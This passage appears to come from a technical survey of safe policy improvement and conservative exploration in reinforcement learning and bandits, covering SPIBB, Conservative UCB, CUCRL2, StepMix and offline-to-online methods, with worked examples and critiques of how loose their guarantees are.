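The tests so far accept or reject a policy as a whole, so a candidate that improves on the baseline in common states may still fail the test because of a few rare ones. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) instead restrict the new policy wherever the log has too little data. Their method, SPIBB, requires the baseline's action probabilities and a threshold N_∧.

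If a state-action pair has fewer than N_∧ records, the new policy must take that action in that state exactly as often as the baseline does. Suppose the baseline chooses doses A, B and C in some state with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%, and only C has too few records. The new policy keeps C at 20% and gives the other 80% to whichever of A and B has the higher estimated value in the empirical model. SPIBB repeats this in every state until the policy stops changing.

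With probability at least 1−δ, the new policy's value is at least the baseline's minus ζ, where

ζ = (4V_max/(1−γ)) √( (2/N_∧) ln(2SA·2^S/δ) ) − G.

Here V_max is an upper bound on the size of the total reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and G is the improvement that the empirical model predicts. The guarantee is only relative to the baseline, and it allows the new policy to perform worse than the baseline whenever ζ is positive. The theory also assumes that the baseline policy collected the logged data.

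At practical thresholds, the permitted loss ζ is too large for the bound to be useful. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a gridworld with 25 states and 4 actions, where total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.95. With N_∧ = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term of ζ is about 128, while the largest possible loss is 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 33 million records for each state-action pair outside the fallback.

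SPIBB did much better than its guarantee. Laroche and colleagues repeated the experiment 100,000 times with new logs and recorded average performance over all runs and over the worst 1%. Choosing the best policy in the empirical model beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced policies far worse than it, even with large logs, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the estimates for those actions rested on one or two records. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs, except with a low threshold and only 10 episodes. High-confidence policy improvement was nearly as safe but improved less.

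Pessimistic methods without a baseline were less reliable. A robust planner, which maximised the worst-case value over all plausible models, produced a policy that stayed in the middle of the grid, where there was the most data, instead of heading for the goal. A method that reduced rewards for rarely tried actions did well on average, but only with a finely tuned penalty, and it had some very bad runs on small logs.

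How much it helps to fall back on the baseline policy depends on how good that policy is. In randomly generated MDPs with a very good baseline, only SPIBB avoided doing worse than the baseline in the worst 1% of runs. With a poor baseline, SPIBB was too cautious on small logs, and methods that didn't use the baseline were better on average and also safe.

Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, reduce the data requirement by pooling records. If an analyst knows that a robot slips with the same unknown probability in every square, records from all squares can count towards the threshold for each square. Separately, they remove actions that cannot be part of an optimal policy under any possible transition probabilities. They tested both methods on five problems with 1,024 random seeds each. Pooling reduced data requirements by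 more than two orders of magnitude in a gridworld and a rock-paper-scissors game, and removing actions reduced them by about two orders of magnitude in the two problems where it had any effect.

Pooling also made some of the worst runs worse, because one bad estimate then affected many state-action pairs. Engelen and colleagues note that all the losses stayed within the permitted loss, ζ, but ζ was about 2,895 in the Taxi problem and 41 in the 20-round rock-paper-scissors game with a threshold of 200. If each round were worth at most one point either way, no policy could lose more than 40 points to another, so a permitted loss of 41 would not exclude any policy. Raising the threshold to 1,000 reduced ζ to 19.

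*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) applies a similar idea to single decisions. The learned policy may abstain on uncertain cases, which go to the baseline, and separate data provide a lower bound on the gain. In simulations with at least 1,000 records, this method found improvements more often than two versions of high-confidence policy improvement, with competitive error rates. With 500 records or fewer, a method called EWM did better than all three.

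Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) observe in *Deep SPI* that existing guarantees of safe improvement mostly cover offline, tabular problems. By keeping each new policy close to the current one, they derive similar guarantees for neural networks that learn online.

### What expected reward leaves out

A policy can have a higher expected reward than the baseline and still produce more bad outcomes. Suppose the baseline gives every patient a reward of 0.60, while the candidate gives 70% of patients a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The candidate's mean is 0.70, so with enough data it passes all three tests, even though 30% of patients get 0 instead of 0.60.

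The worst-run figures for SPIBB average over the logs that led to the worst policies, but each policy's score is still an expected reward. The figures therefore don't measure the risk of terrible individual episodes, which even a policy from a good run could have.

To limit bad individual episodes, the analyst can bound a quantile of the total reward. The simplest way is to fix a threshold, such as 0.3, and score each episode 1 if its total falls below it and 0 otherwise. If 5% of 2,000 episodes fall below the threshold, the upper bound on the true share from Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05 is 7.7%, so on average at least 92.3% of future episodes will reach 0.3. The hospital can require such a bound in addition to a sufficient lower bound on the mean.

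Ruling out rare disasters takes much more data, because a log can easily contain none of them. Even with no deaths among 2,000 patients, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 1 in 670. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level would take about 30,000 patients without a death. A test on expected reward doesn't require showing this. If the reward for a death is only 1 below the reward for a recovery, a gain of 0.01 for every patient outweighs one extra death per 10,000.

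A separate constraint prevents gains in reward from compensating for such harm. Cho and colleagues distinguish a goal outcome, such as keeping customers, from guardrail outcomes, such as the cost of sending messages. They compute joint lower bounds on the change in every guardrail outcome and allow each outcome to fall by no more than a chosen percentage of its baseline value. Joint bounds require dividing δ between the outcomes, but when deciding whether to deploy a single candidate fixed in advance, each constraint can be tested at the full δ. A candidate that violates a constraint can be deployed only if the test for that constraint misses the violation, which has probability at most δ.

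In an MDP, the constraint can limit the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that SPIBB's guarantee merely assumes that the baseline is safe. Their method puts a Hoeffding interval around each transition probability. For every action, it then calculates the worst-case probability of entering an unsafe state before reaching a target, assuming the safest possible choices afterwards. If this probability is too high, the method removes the action from both the baseline and the new policy. The analyst must know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

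Galesloot and colleagues compared the methods on four problems, the largest with 118,000 states, and ran each experiment 1,000 times. The restriction improved the average and the worst 1% of runs on small logs but made little difference on large ones. In the largest problem, a Pac-Man maze, the worst 1% of runs with the restriction were better than the average run without it at every log size. In a problem about crossing a frozen lake, policies learned from small logs avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

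Their limit applies to each action separately and does not account for risks already taken. Suppose the limit is 20% and every step offers an action with a 19% chance of disaster, after which a risk-free route is available. The method allows that action each time. A policy that takes it ten times in a row has an 88% chance of disaster, so limiting the risk of a whole episode requires a separate test.

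These constraints only cover harms that someone has measured. If a new dose damages patients' kidneys a year later and the log ends when they leave hospital, the dose can pass every test on reward, quantiles and recorded harm. The hospital would have to follow patients for longer before any bound could reflect the damage.

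## How can a learner explore without falling below a baseline?

A learner can explore without falling below a baseline if it first collects more reward than the required minimum, then risks only the surplus it can confirm with lower confidence bounds. Because it keeps choosing actions, it can gather data that a one-off deployment test would lack, but it must limit its losses while doing so.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. The current website is the default arm, with mean reward r₀, and there are K alternatives. If a₁, …, a_t are the arms played so far, then after every round t they must satisfy

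r(a₁) + r(a₂) + … + r(a_t) ≥ (1−α) t r₀,

where α is the share of the default's reward that the company can afford to lose. The condition must hold in all rounds together with probability at least 1−δ. A learner therefore can't make a large loss in the first week and recover it later.

### The budget test

The algorithm of Wu and colleagues, Conservative UCB, begins with a known r₀, which is reasonable for a website that has run for years. Each round has four steps:

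1. The learner computes a lower and an upper bound for each alternative, using widths that hold at every number of pulls, and raises negative lower bounds to 0. Both bounds for the default are r₀.
2. It proposes the arm with the highest upper bound.
3. It adds up the current lower bounds of the arms it has played, counting each arm once per play, and then adds the proposed arm's lower bound.
4. If this total is at least (1−α) t r₀, it plays the proposed arm. Otherwise it plays the default.

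On the good event, the total in step 3 is no higher than the true sum of mean rewards, so an arm that passes the test can't break the constraint. Playing the default can't break it either, because it adds r₀ to the sum and only (1−α)r₀ to the requirement.

Suppose r₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. The requirement rises by 0.45 per round, so each default play adds 0.05 to the surplus. If the learner knows nothing about an arm, the arm's lower bound is 0, and pulling it reduces the surplus by 0.45. Nine default plays therefore build enough surplus for one such pull.

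| Round | Confirmed total with the unknown arm | Required total | Arm played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | Default |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.25 | Default |
| 9 | 4.0 | 4.05 | Default |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.50 | Unknown arm |
| 11 | 4.5 | 4.95 | Default |
| 20 | 9.0 | 9.00 | Unknown arm |

The price of a first pull is (1−α)/α default plays, whatever r₀ is. With α = 0.01 it is 99.

The table assumes that the arm's lower bound is still 0 after its first pull. This holds even if the reward was 1, because one reward is very weak evidence about the mean. To see how long the nine-to-one pattern lasts, suppose the only alternative has an average reward that stays at 0.60, and the learner uses the normal mixture bound from the earlier comparison of widths, with δ = 0.05. The lower bound first rises above 0 after 25 pulls. The first 26 pulls require 234 default plays, and after that the learner never needs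 the default again.

The change is so abrupt because step 3 applies the current lower bound to every past pull. After 100 pulls the lower bound is 0.41, so those pulls count for a total of 41 in the test, although the first 25 counted for nothing when the learner made them. With α = 0.01 instead of 0.1, the learner would need about 2,570 default plays before it could explore freely.

When the test fails, the learner could play the arm with the highest lower bound instead of the default arm. If the confidence bounds hold, this builds the surplus at least as fast and loses less reward. Wu and colleagues recommend this choice in practice, though they argue that it improves the regret by at most a constant factor.

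### What the constraint costs

A simple way to meet the constraint is to play only the default until the surplus covers the largest regret (total loss against the best arm) that a UCB algorithm could have over the whole run, and then to run that algorithm freely. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst. Over T rounds, its worst-case guarantee is of order √(KT)/(αr₀), ignoring logarithms, while that of Conservative UCB is of order

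√(KT) + K/(αr₀).

With four alternatives, 10,000 rounds, α = 0.1 and r₀ = 0.5, these expressions give a regret of 4,000 for BudgetFirst and 280 for Conservative UCB, compared with 200 for an unconstrained UCB algorithm. The constraint multiplies BudgetFirst's regret by 20, but it adds only a fixed amount (apart from logarithms) to Conservative UCB's, which becomes a smaller share of the total as the number of rounds grows.

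No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Wu and colleagues prove that, once T is large enough relative to K and 1/α, any algorithm that meets the constraint on average has, on some problem, regret of at least a constant times the larger of √(KT) and K/(αr₀). The proof uses the constraint only in the last round, so enforcing it in every round worsens the best possible worst-case rate by at most a logarithmic factor.

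It can still make a noticeable difference on a particular problem. In simulations, the default had a mean of 0.5, one alternative had 0.6 and three had 0.4. Unbalanced MOSS, an earlier algorithm, was tuned to meet the constraint only by the final round. It had low regret because it could explore at the start, but it broke the constraint in early rounds. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB. Each result averaged about 4,000 runs, so chance had little effect on the comparison, but every run used the same five means.

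How much reward the learner loses also depends on the problem. Each default play loses little if the default is nearly optimal, and the learner discards most alternatives after a few pulls if they are clearly bad.

### When the default's mean is unknown

A default that is itself fairly new has an uncertain mean, and r₀ appears on both sides of the test. If the learner has played the default D times before round t, the terms involving r₀ combine to

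(D − (1−α)t) r₀.

When the bracket is negative, replacing r₀ with its upper bound is safe, because a better default makes the requirement harder to meet. When it is zero or positive, the default plays alone satisfy the requirement for any r₀, since mean rewards are never negative. With α = 0.1, nine default plays are therefore still enough to allow the first exploratory pull, as 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

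Wu and colleagues prove nearly the same regret bound when r₀ is unknown, with a constant of 7 instead of 6 in the constraint term. In the simulations, not knowing r₀ made only a small difference.

### When the constraint concerns the money received

The constraint so far applies to the mean rewards of the arms played, so a company could satisfy it and still run out of money through bad luck. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, instead require the total reward actually received through each round t to be at least (1−α) t r₀, with certainty. Their motivating cases include a start-up that must earn enough to service its debt.

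Their algorithm, GenCB, needs no confidence bounds for its test. It adds up the rewards received so far, counts the next pull as 0, and explores if the total still meets the requirement. Suppose α = 0.1 and the default always yields 0.5. After nine default plays, GenCB pulls an unknown arm, as Conservative UCB does. If that pull yields 1, the total is 5.5. The requirements for rounds 11 and 12 are 4.95 and 5.40, so GenCB can explore in both rounds even if round 11 yields 0. Conservative UCB would need nine more default plays before exploring again. GenCB would also need nine more if the first exploratory pull yielded 0.

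The certainty comes from Du and colleagues' assumption that the default's reward is a known constant, or at least always lies in a known interval above 0. If the reward were 0 or 1 with equal probability, a learner could break the constraint in the first round even by playing the default. Estimating r₀ would not help, because the violation would come from the variation in the default's reward.

GenCB's expected regret exceeds that of the underlying bandit algorithm by at most a term that doesn't grow with T. The corresponding term for Conservative UCB grows with ln T.

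Wu and colleagues also consider received rewards in a harder setting, where the default again gives a fixed reward but an adversary may choose the other arms' rewards. The test still works, but the extra regret in their bound is of order K/(αr₀)² instead of K/(αr₀), ignoring logarithms. They leave open whether a better algorithm or a better proof could remove the difference.

### Conservative exploration in MDPs

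In an MDP, an action can do no immediate harm but still lead to a state from which even the baseline policy does badly, so returning to the baseline doesn't always start rebuilding the surplus at once. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) first had to decide what the constraint should compare.

One constraint requires the expected total reward of the sequence of policies the learner has actually used to be at least (1−α) times the baseline's expected total from the same starting state, where α is the fraction of the baseline's reward the learner may give up. If the constraint applied to the rewards received instead, even the optimal policy would sometimes break it through unlucky transitions, and allowing for luck would take a margin that grows like √t over t steps. A constraint on the average over all possible runs of the learning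 algorithm would be hard to check, because the learner sees only one run and can't estimate that average well.

When every episode has H steps and starts in the same state, the constraint has the same form as in bandits. After k episodes, the values of the k policies used must add up to at least (1−α)k times the baseline's value. The learner computes a lower bound on each policy's value with the backward recursion, subtracting a penalty at every step, and uses the sum of these bounds to test the constraint.

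Without episodes that return to a fixed start, the learner has to allow for the state in which each policy begins. If a policy's long-run average reward per step is g, its expected total over T steps lies between Tg − w and Tg + w, where w measures how much the starting state can matter. The algorithm CUCRL2 uses this fact in its safety check:

1. An optimistic algorithm, UCRL2, finds the set of MDPs consistent with the data and proposes the policy with the highest average reward in any of them.
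2. CUCRL2 computes the lowest average reward g⁻ that the proposed policy has in any of these MDPs, together with its w.
3. It plays the policy if Σ (T_j g_j⁻ − w_j) ≥ (1−α)(t g_b + w_b), and otherwise plays the baseline.

The sum runs over all the policies used so far and the proposed one, T_j is the number of steps for policy j, and t is the total number of steps. The baseline's average g_b and its w_b are known from experience, or the learner can replace them with cautious estimates. (The test printed in the paper omits the factor 1−α for past policies, but without it playing the baseline would never build a surplus.)

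The learner can't predict how long it will keep the proposed policy, but CUCRL2 limits each period to one step more than the last. If the lower confidence bound on the policy's average reward is below the required level, the test includes the shortfall over a period of maximum length. If the bound is above that level, the test leaves out the surplus.

The regret grows like √T, as it does for UCRL2, and the constraint holds at every step with high probability. But the learner may play the baseline for on the order of √T steps, while in a bandit this number grows only logarithmically. One reason is that every policy change subtracts another w from the confirmed total. With fixed-length episodes, the number of baseline episodes grows logarithmically, as in a bandit.

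The guarantee also requires every policy to reach every state eventually, and it weakens as the slowest policy takes longer to travel between states. A pessimistic evaluation must account for the worst a given policy could do, and the policy might take very long to leave a poor state. Garcelon and colleagues don't know whether this dependence is avoidable.

CUCRL2 was run on a stock-ordering problem with room for six items. The baseline earned 0.565 per month on average, about 94% of the optimal 0.603. In 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 never broke the constraint at any α tried. UCRL2 broke it for a substantial part of the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small. At first CUCRL2 lost reward at the same rate as the baseline, and it took longer to start exploring when α was smaller. The experiments re-evaluated old policies with new data, which improves the test but isn't covered by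 the regret proof.

### A minimum for every episode

A cumulative constraint permits a terrible episode if the learner has built up enough surplus in earlier episodes. This may be acceptable in the website example, but a surplus from nine patients doesn't make up for giving the tenth a treatment expected to do nothing. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* requires the policy in every episode to have a value of at least ρ, again with probability at least 1−δ over the whole run. The baseline's value must exceed ρ by some margin κ.

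Surplus reward from earlier episodes then can't offset a later shortfall, so the algorithm, StepMix, uses lower bounds to limit exploration within each episode. It finds an optimistic policy and builds H+1 candidates, where candidate h follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy afterwards. StepMix takes the smallest h whose candidate has a lower bound of at least ρ, and mixes that candidate with candidate h−1, which switches to the optimistic policy one step earlier.

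Suppose ρ = 6, and the lower bounds are 6.4 for candidate 4 and 5.6 for candidate 3. The two differ only at step 4, where candidate 4 follows the baseline and candidate 3 follows the optimistic policy. StepMix tosses a fair coin at that step to choose between them. Because the candidates agree at every other step, the mixture's true value is the average of their true values, so it is at least (6.4 + 5.6)/2 = 6 if both lower bounds hold. If no candidate passes, StepMix plays the baseline, which is safe by assumption, and collects more data.

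A simpler version, EpsMix, randomly chooses either the optimistic policy or the baseline at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. If their lower bounds are 4 and 7 and the required value ρ is 6, it chooses the optimistic policy with probability 1/3. The average lower bound then meets the requirement, but in a third of such episodes the learner follows a policy whose lower bound is only 4. A patient who cares about the value of the policy actually chosen would therefore prefer StepMix.

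Over N episodes, StepMix's regret is of order √(H³SAN), the best possible rate without any constraint, plus a term that depends on N only through logarithms. That term contains H³SAΔ₀/κ², where Δ₀ is the baseline's sub-optimality. The paper describes the term as matching, up to a constant, a known lower bound for the cumulative constraint, but that bound contains H³SAΔ₀/(κ(κ+Δ₀)). The two expressions are close when Δ₀ is no larger than κ. With Δ₀ = 1 and κ = 0.1, StepMix's is 11 times as large, so there may be room for improvement when the baseline is poor and the margin is small.

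In ten trials per setting on a random MDP with five states, five actions and three steps, StepMix and EpsMix reached the optimal policy without breaking the constraint. An unconstrained optimistic algorithm also reached it but broke the constraint in early episodes. In a smaller MDP, the paper also compared StepMix with two algorithms designed for more general safety constraints. DOPE left the baseline earlier than StepMix but had higher regret, and OptPess-LP never left it.

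StepMix can also start without a baseline policy if it has a log from an unknown policy whose value exceeds ρ. The learner first runs VI-LCB on the log and uses the resulting policy as its baseline. The log must contain on the order of H⁵SA/κ'² episodes, where κ' is half the logging policy's margin over ρ.

### Starting from logged data

A learner with logged data often has no trusted default, but it can use the arm with the highest lower confidence bound as one. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* uses this arm in a budget test inspired by conservative bandits. Besides regret, the paper measures how much reward a learner loses compared with the logging policy.

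By this measure, the better rule depends on the number of rounds T. Suppose all m logged records come from a single arm out of A. In the worst case, the LCB rule loses on the order of T/√m against the logging policy and the UCB rule loses on the order of √(AT), for T up to about Am. With 20 arms and 2,000 records, these expressions give 4.5 for LCB and 63 for UCB at T = 200, and 894 for both at T = 40,000. For longer runs, the UCB rule has the better guarantee. If the log is spread evenly over the arms, the UCB rule's guarantee is at least as good for every T, because no arm is much less certain than the others.

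The paper's algorithm, OTO, moves between the two rules. Let ℓ be the highest lower bound computed from the log, and let w be the average width of the arms' bounds, weighted by their shares of the log. A parameter c sets how much exploration to allow. OTO fixes a safe level of ℓ − cw and proposes the arm with the highest upper bound. It then computes a budget from

- the lower bound of each arm it played optimistically, minus the safe level, summed over those plays,
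- the proposed arm's lower bound minus the safe level, and
- cw for each pessimistic play so far and for each round that remains.

If the budget is positive, OTO plays the proposed arm. Otherwise, it plays the arm with the highest lower bound. On the good event, this pessimistic play earns at least ℓ, which is cw above the safe level. The budget counts the remaining rounds, so it includes what the learner could still earn by playing pessimistically until the end.

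Suppose ℓ = 0.45 and cw = 0.05, so the safe level is 0.40. With 1,000 rounds, OTO can begin with 111 pulls of arms whose lower bounds stay at 0. With 10 rounds it can make one such pull, and with five it can make none. If the lower bounds rise during exploration, the budget recovers and the learner can continue exploring.

Conservative UCB builds up a reward margin before it explores, while OTO, when the horizon is known, explores first and relies on later rounds to make up the losses. Exploring early leaves more rounds in which to use the information, but the protection then applies only to the total at the end of the run, not to every round. When the horizon is unknown, OTO starts with a guess of two rounds and doubles it each time that many rounds have passed, so it explores more just after each doubling.

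With high probability, OTO loses at most (1+c)wT against the logging policy when the horizon is known and at most (1+2c)wT when it is unknown. The LCB rule's bound is wT. OTO's regret bound is of the same order as the UCB rule's plus a term proportional to A/(cw). Raising c brings OTO closer to the UCB rule, and at c = 0 it is the LCB rule.

In the paper's synthetic experiments, 10 of the 20 arms had 200 logged pulls each and the others had none. When the logged arms were the best, the LCB rule had the lowest regret over both 200 and 2,000 rounds. When one unlogged arm had a mean of 0.75 and the logged arms had means of 0.5, the LCB rule did better over 200 rounds and the UCB rule did better over 2,000. Averaged over 200 runs, OTO performed between the two rules or close to the better one. It began by exploring and switched to the LCB rule when the budget ran out. Over 2,000 rounds with the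 good unlogged arm, it never needed to switch if it was given the horizon. When it was not given the horizon, it explored less at first and lost some reward.

The guarantee doesn't explain this good performance. In the 2,000-round experiment with a known horizon, w was about 0.43 and c was 0.2, so the guarantee allowed a loss of 0.51 per round, which is more than the 0.5 the logging policy earned.

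A second experiment used records of more than 11 million mobile advertisements. Each arm was a model that chose which of ten advertisements to show, and the log came from one model already in use. When one of the new models was better than the existing one, the LCB rule earned more over 3,000 rounds and the UCB rule earned more over 300,000. When all the new models were worse, the LCB rule earned more at both horizons. With c = 0.3 or 1, OTO was close to the better rule in every case.

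The usual practice of choosing the model that predicts best on held-out log data did worse than all three bandit methods. The log contained only advertisements that the old model had selected. The old model had the highest prediction error of all eight models on these advertisements, but the second lowest on a representative sample. Trying the models in actual use corrected this bias, which could not be detected from the log alone.

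### Arms that share information

When there are thousands of arms, even one pull of each may take too long. In a linear bandit, each arm has a known list of d features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights shared by all arms. Data on one arm can therefore help estimate the mean rewards of others. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) extends the switching idea to this setting with an algorithm called LinOtO.

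LinOtO again sets a safe level slightly below the highest lower bound from the log. In each round, it adds the current lower bounds of the arms played so far to that of the proposed optimistic arm. If the total exceeds the safe level times the number of rounds so far, it plays the optimistic arm. Otherwise, it plays the pessimistic arm, the one with the highest lower bound. Unlike OTO, it doesn't count future rounds toward the total, so it typically starts with the pessimistic arm and explores once it has built up enough margin over the safe level, as Conservative UCB does.

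The algorithm's regret against the best arm is that of a linear UCB algorithm plus a term for the pessimistic plays, and this term grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The bounds depend on d, with no factor for the number of arms. The loss per round against the logged data is at most of order √(d·β/m), where β is roughly proportional to d, so for a fixed d this bound shrinks like 1/√m as the log grows.

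Chandak and colleagues tested LinOtO with 100 arms, 20 features and 100 logged records of ten sub-optimal arms. Over 1,000 rounds it behaved much like the linear LCB rule, and by 8,000 rounds its regret curve was similar to the linear UCB rule's. When the log included the best arm, the LCB rule had almost no regret, and LinOtO and the UCB rule caught up after a little exploration.

These results come from only five runs per setting. The log was also far too small for the guarantee against the logged data to be useful. With d = 20 and m = 100, the permitted loss is at least 15 per round, while the arms' means in these problems differ by at most 2. Chandak and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory assumes the number of logged records per arm was fixed in advance, which excludes logs from adaptive algorithms, and that the bound on the loss against the log uses the total number of records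 regardless of which arms they cover.
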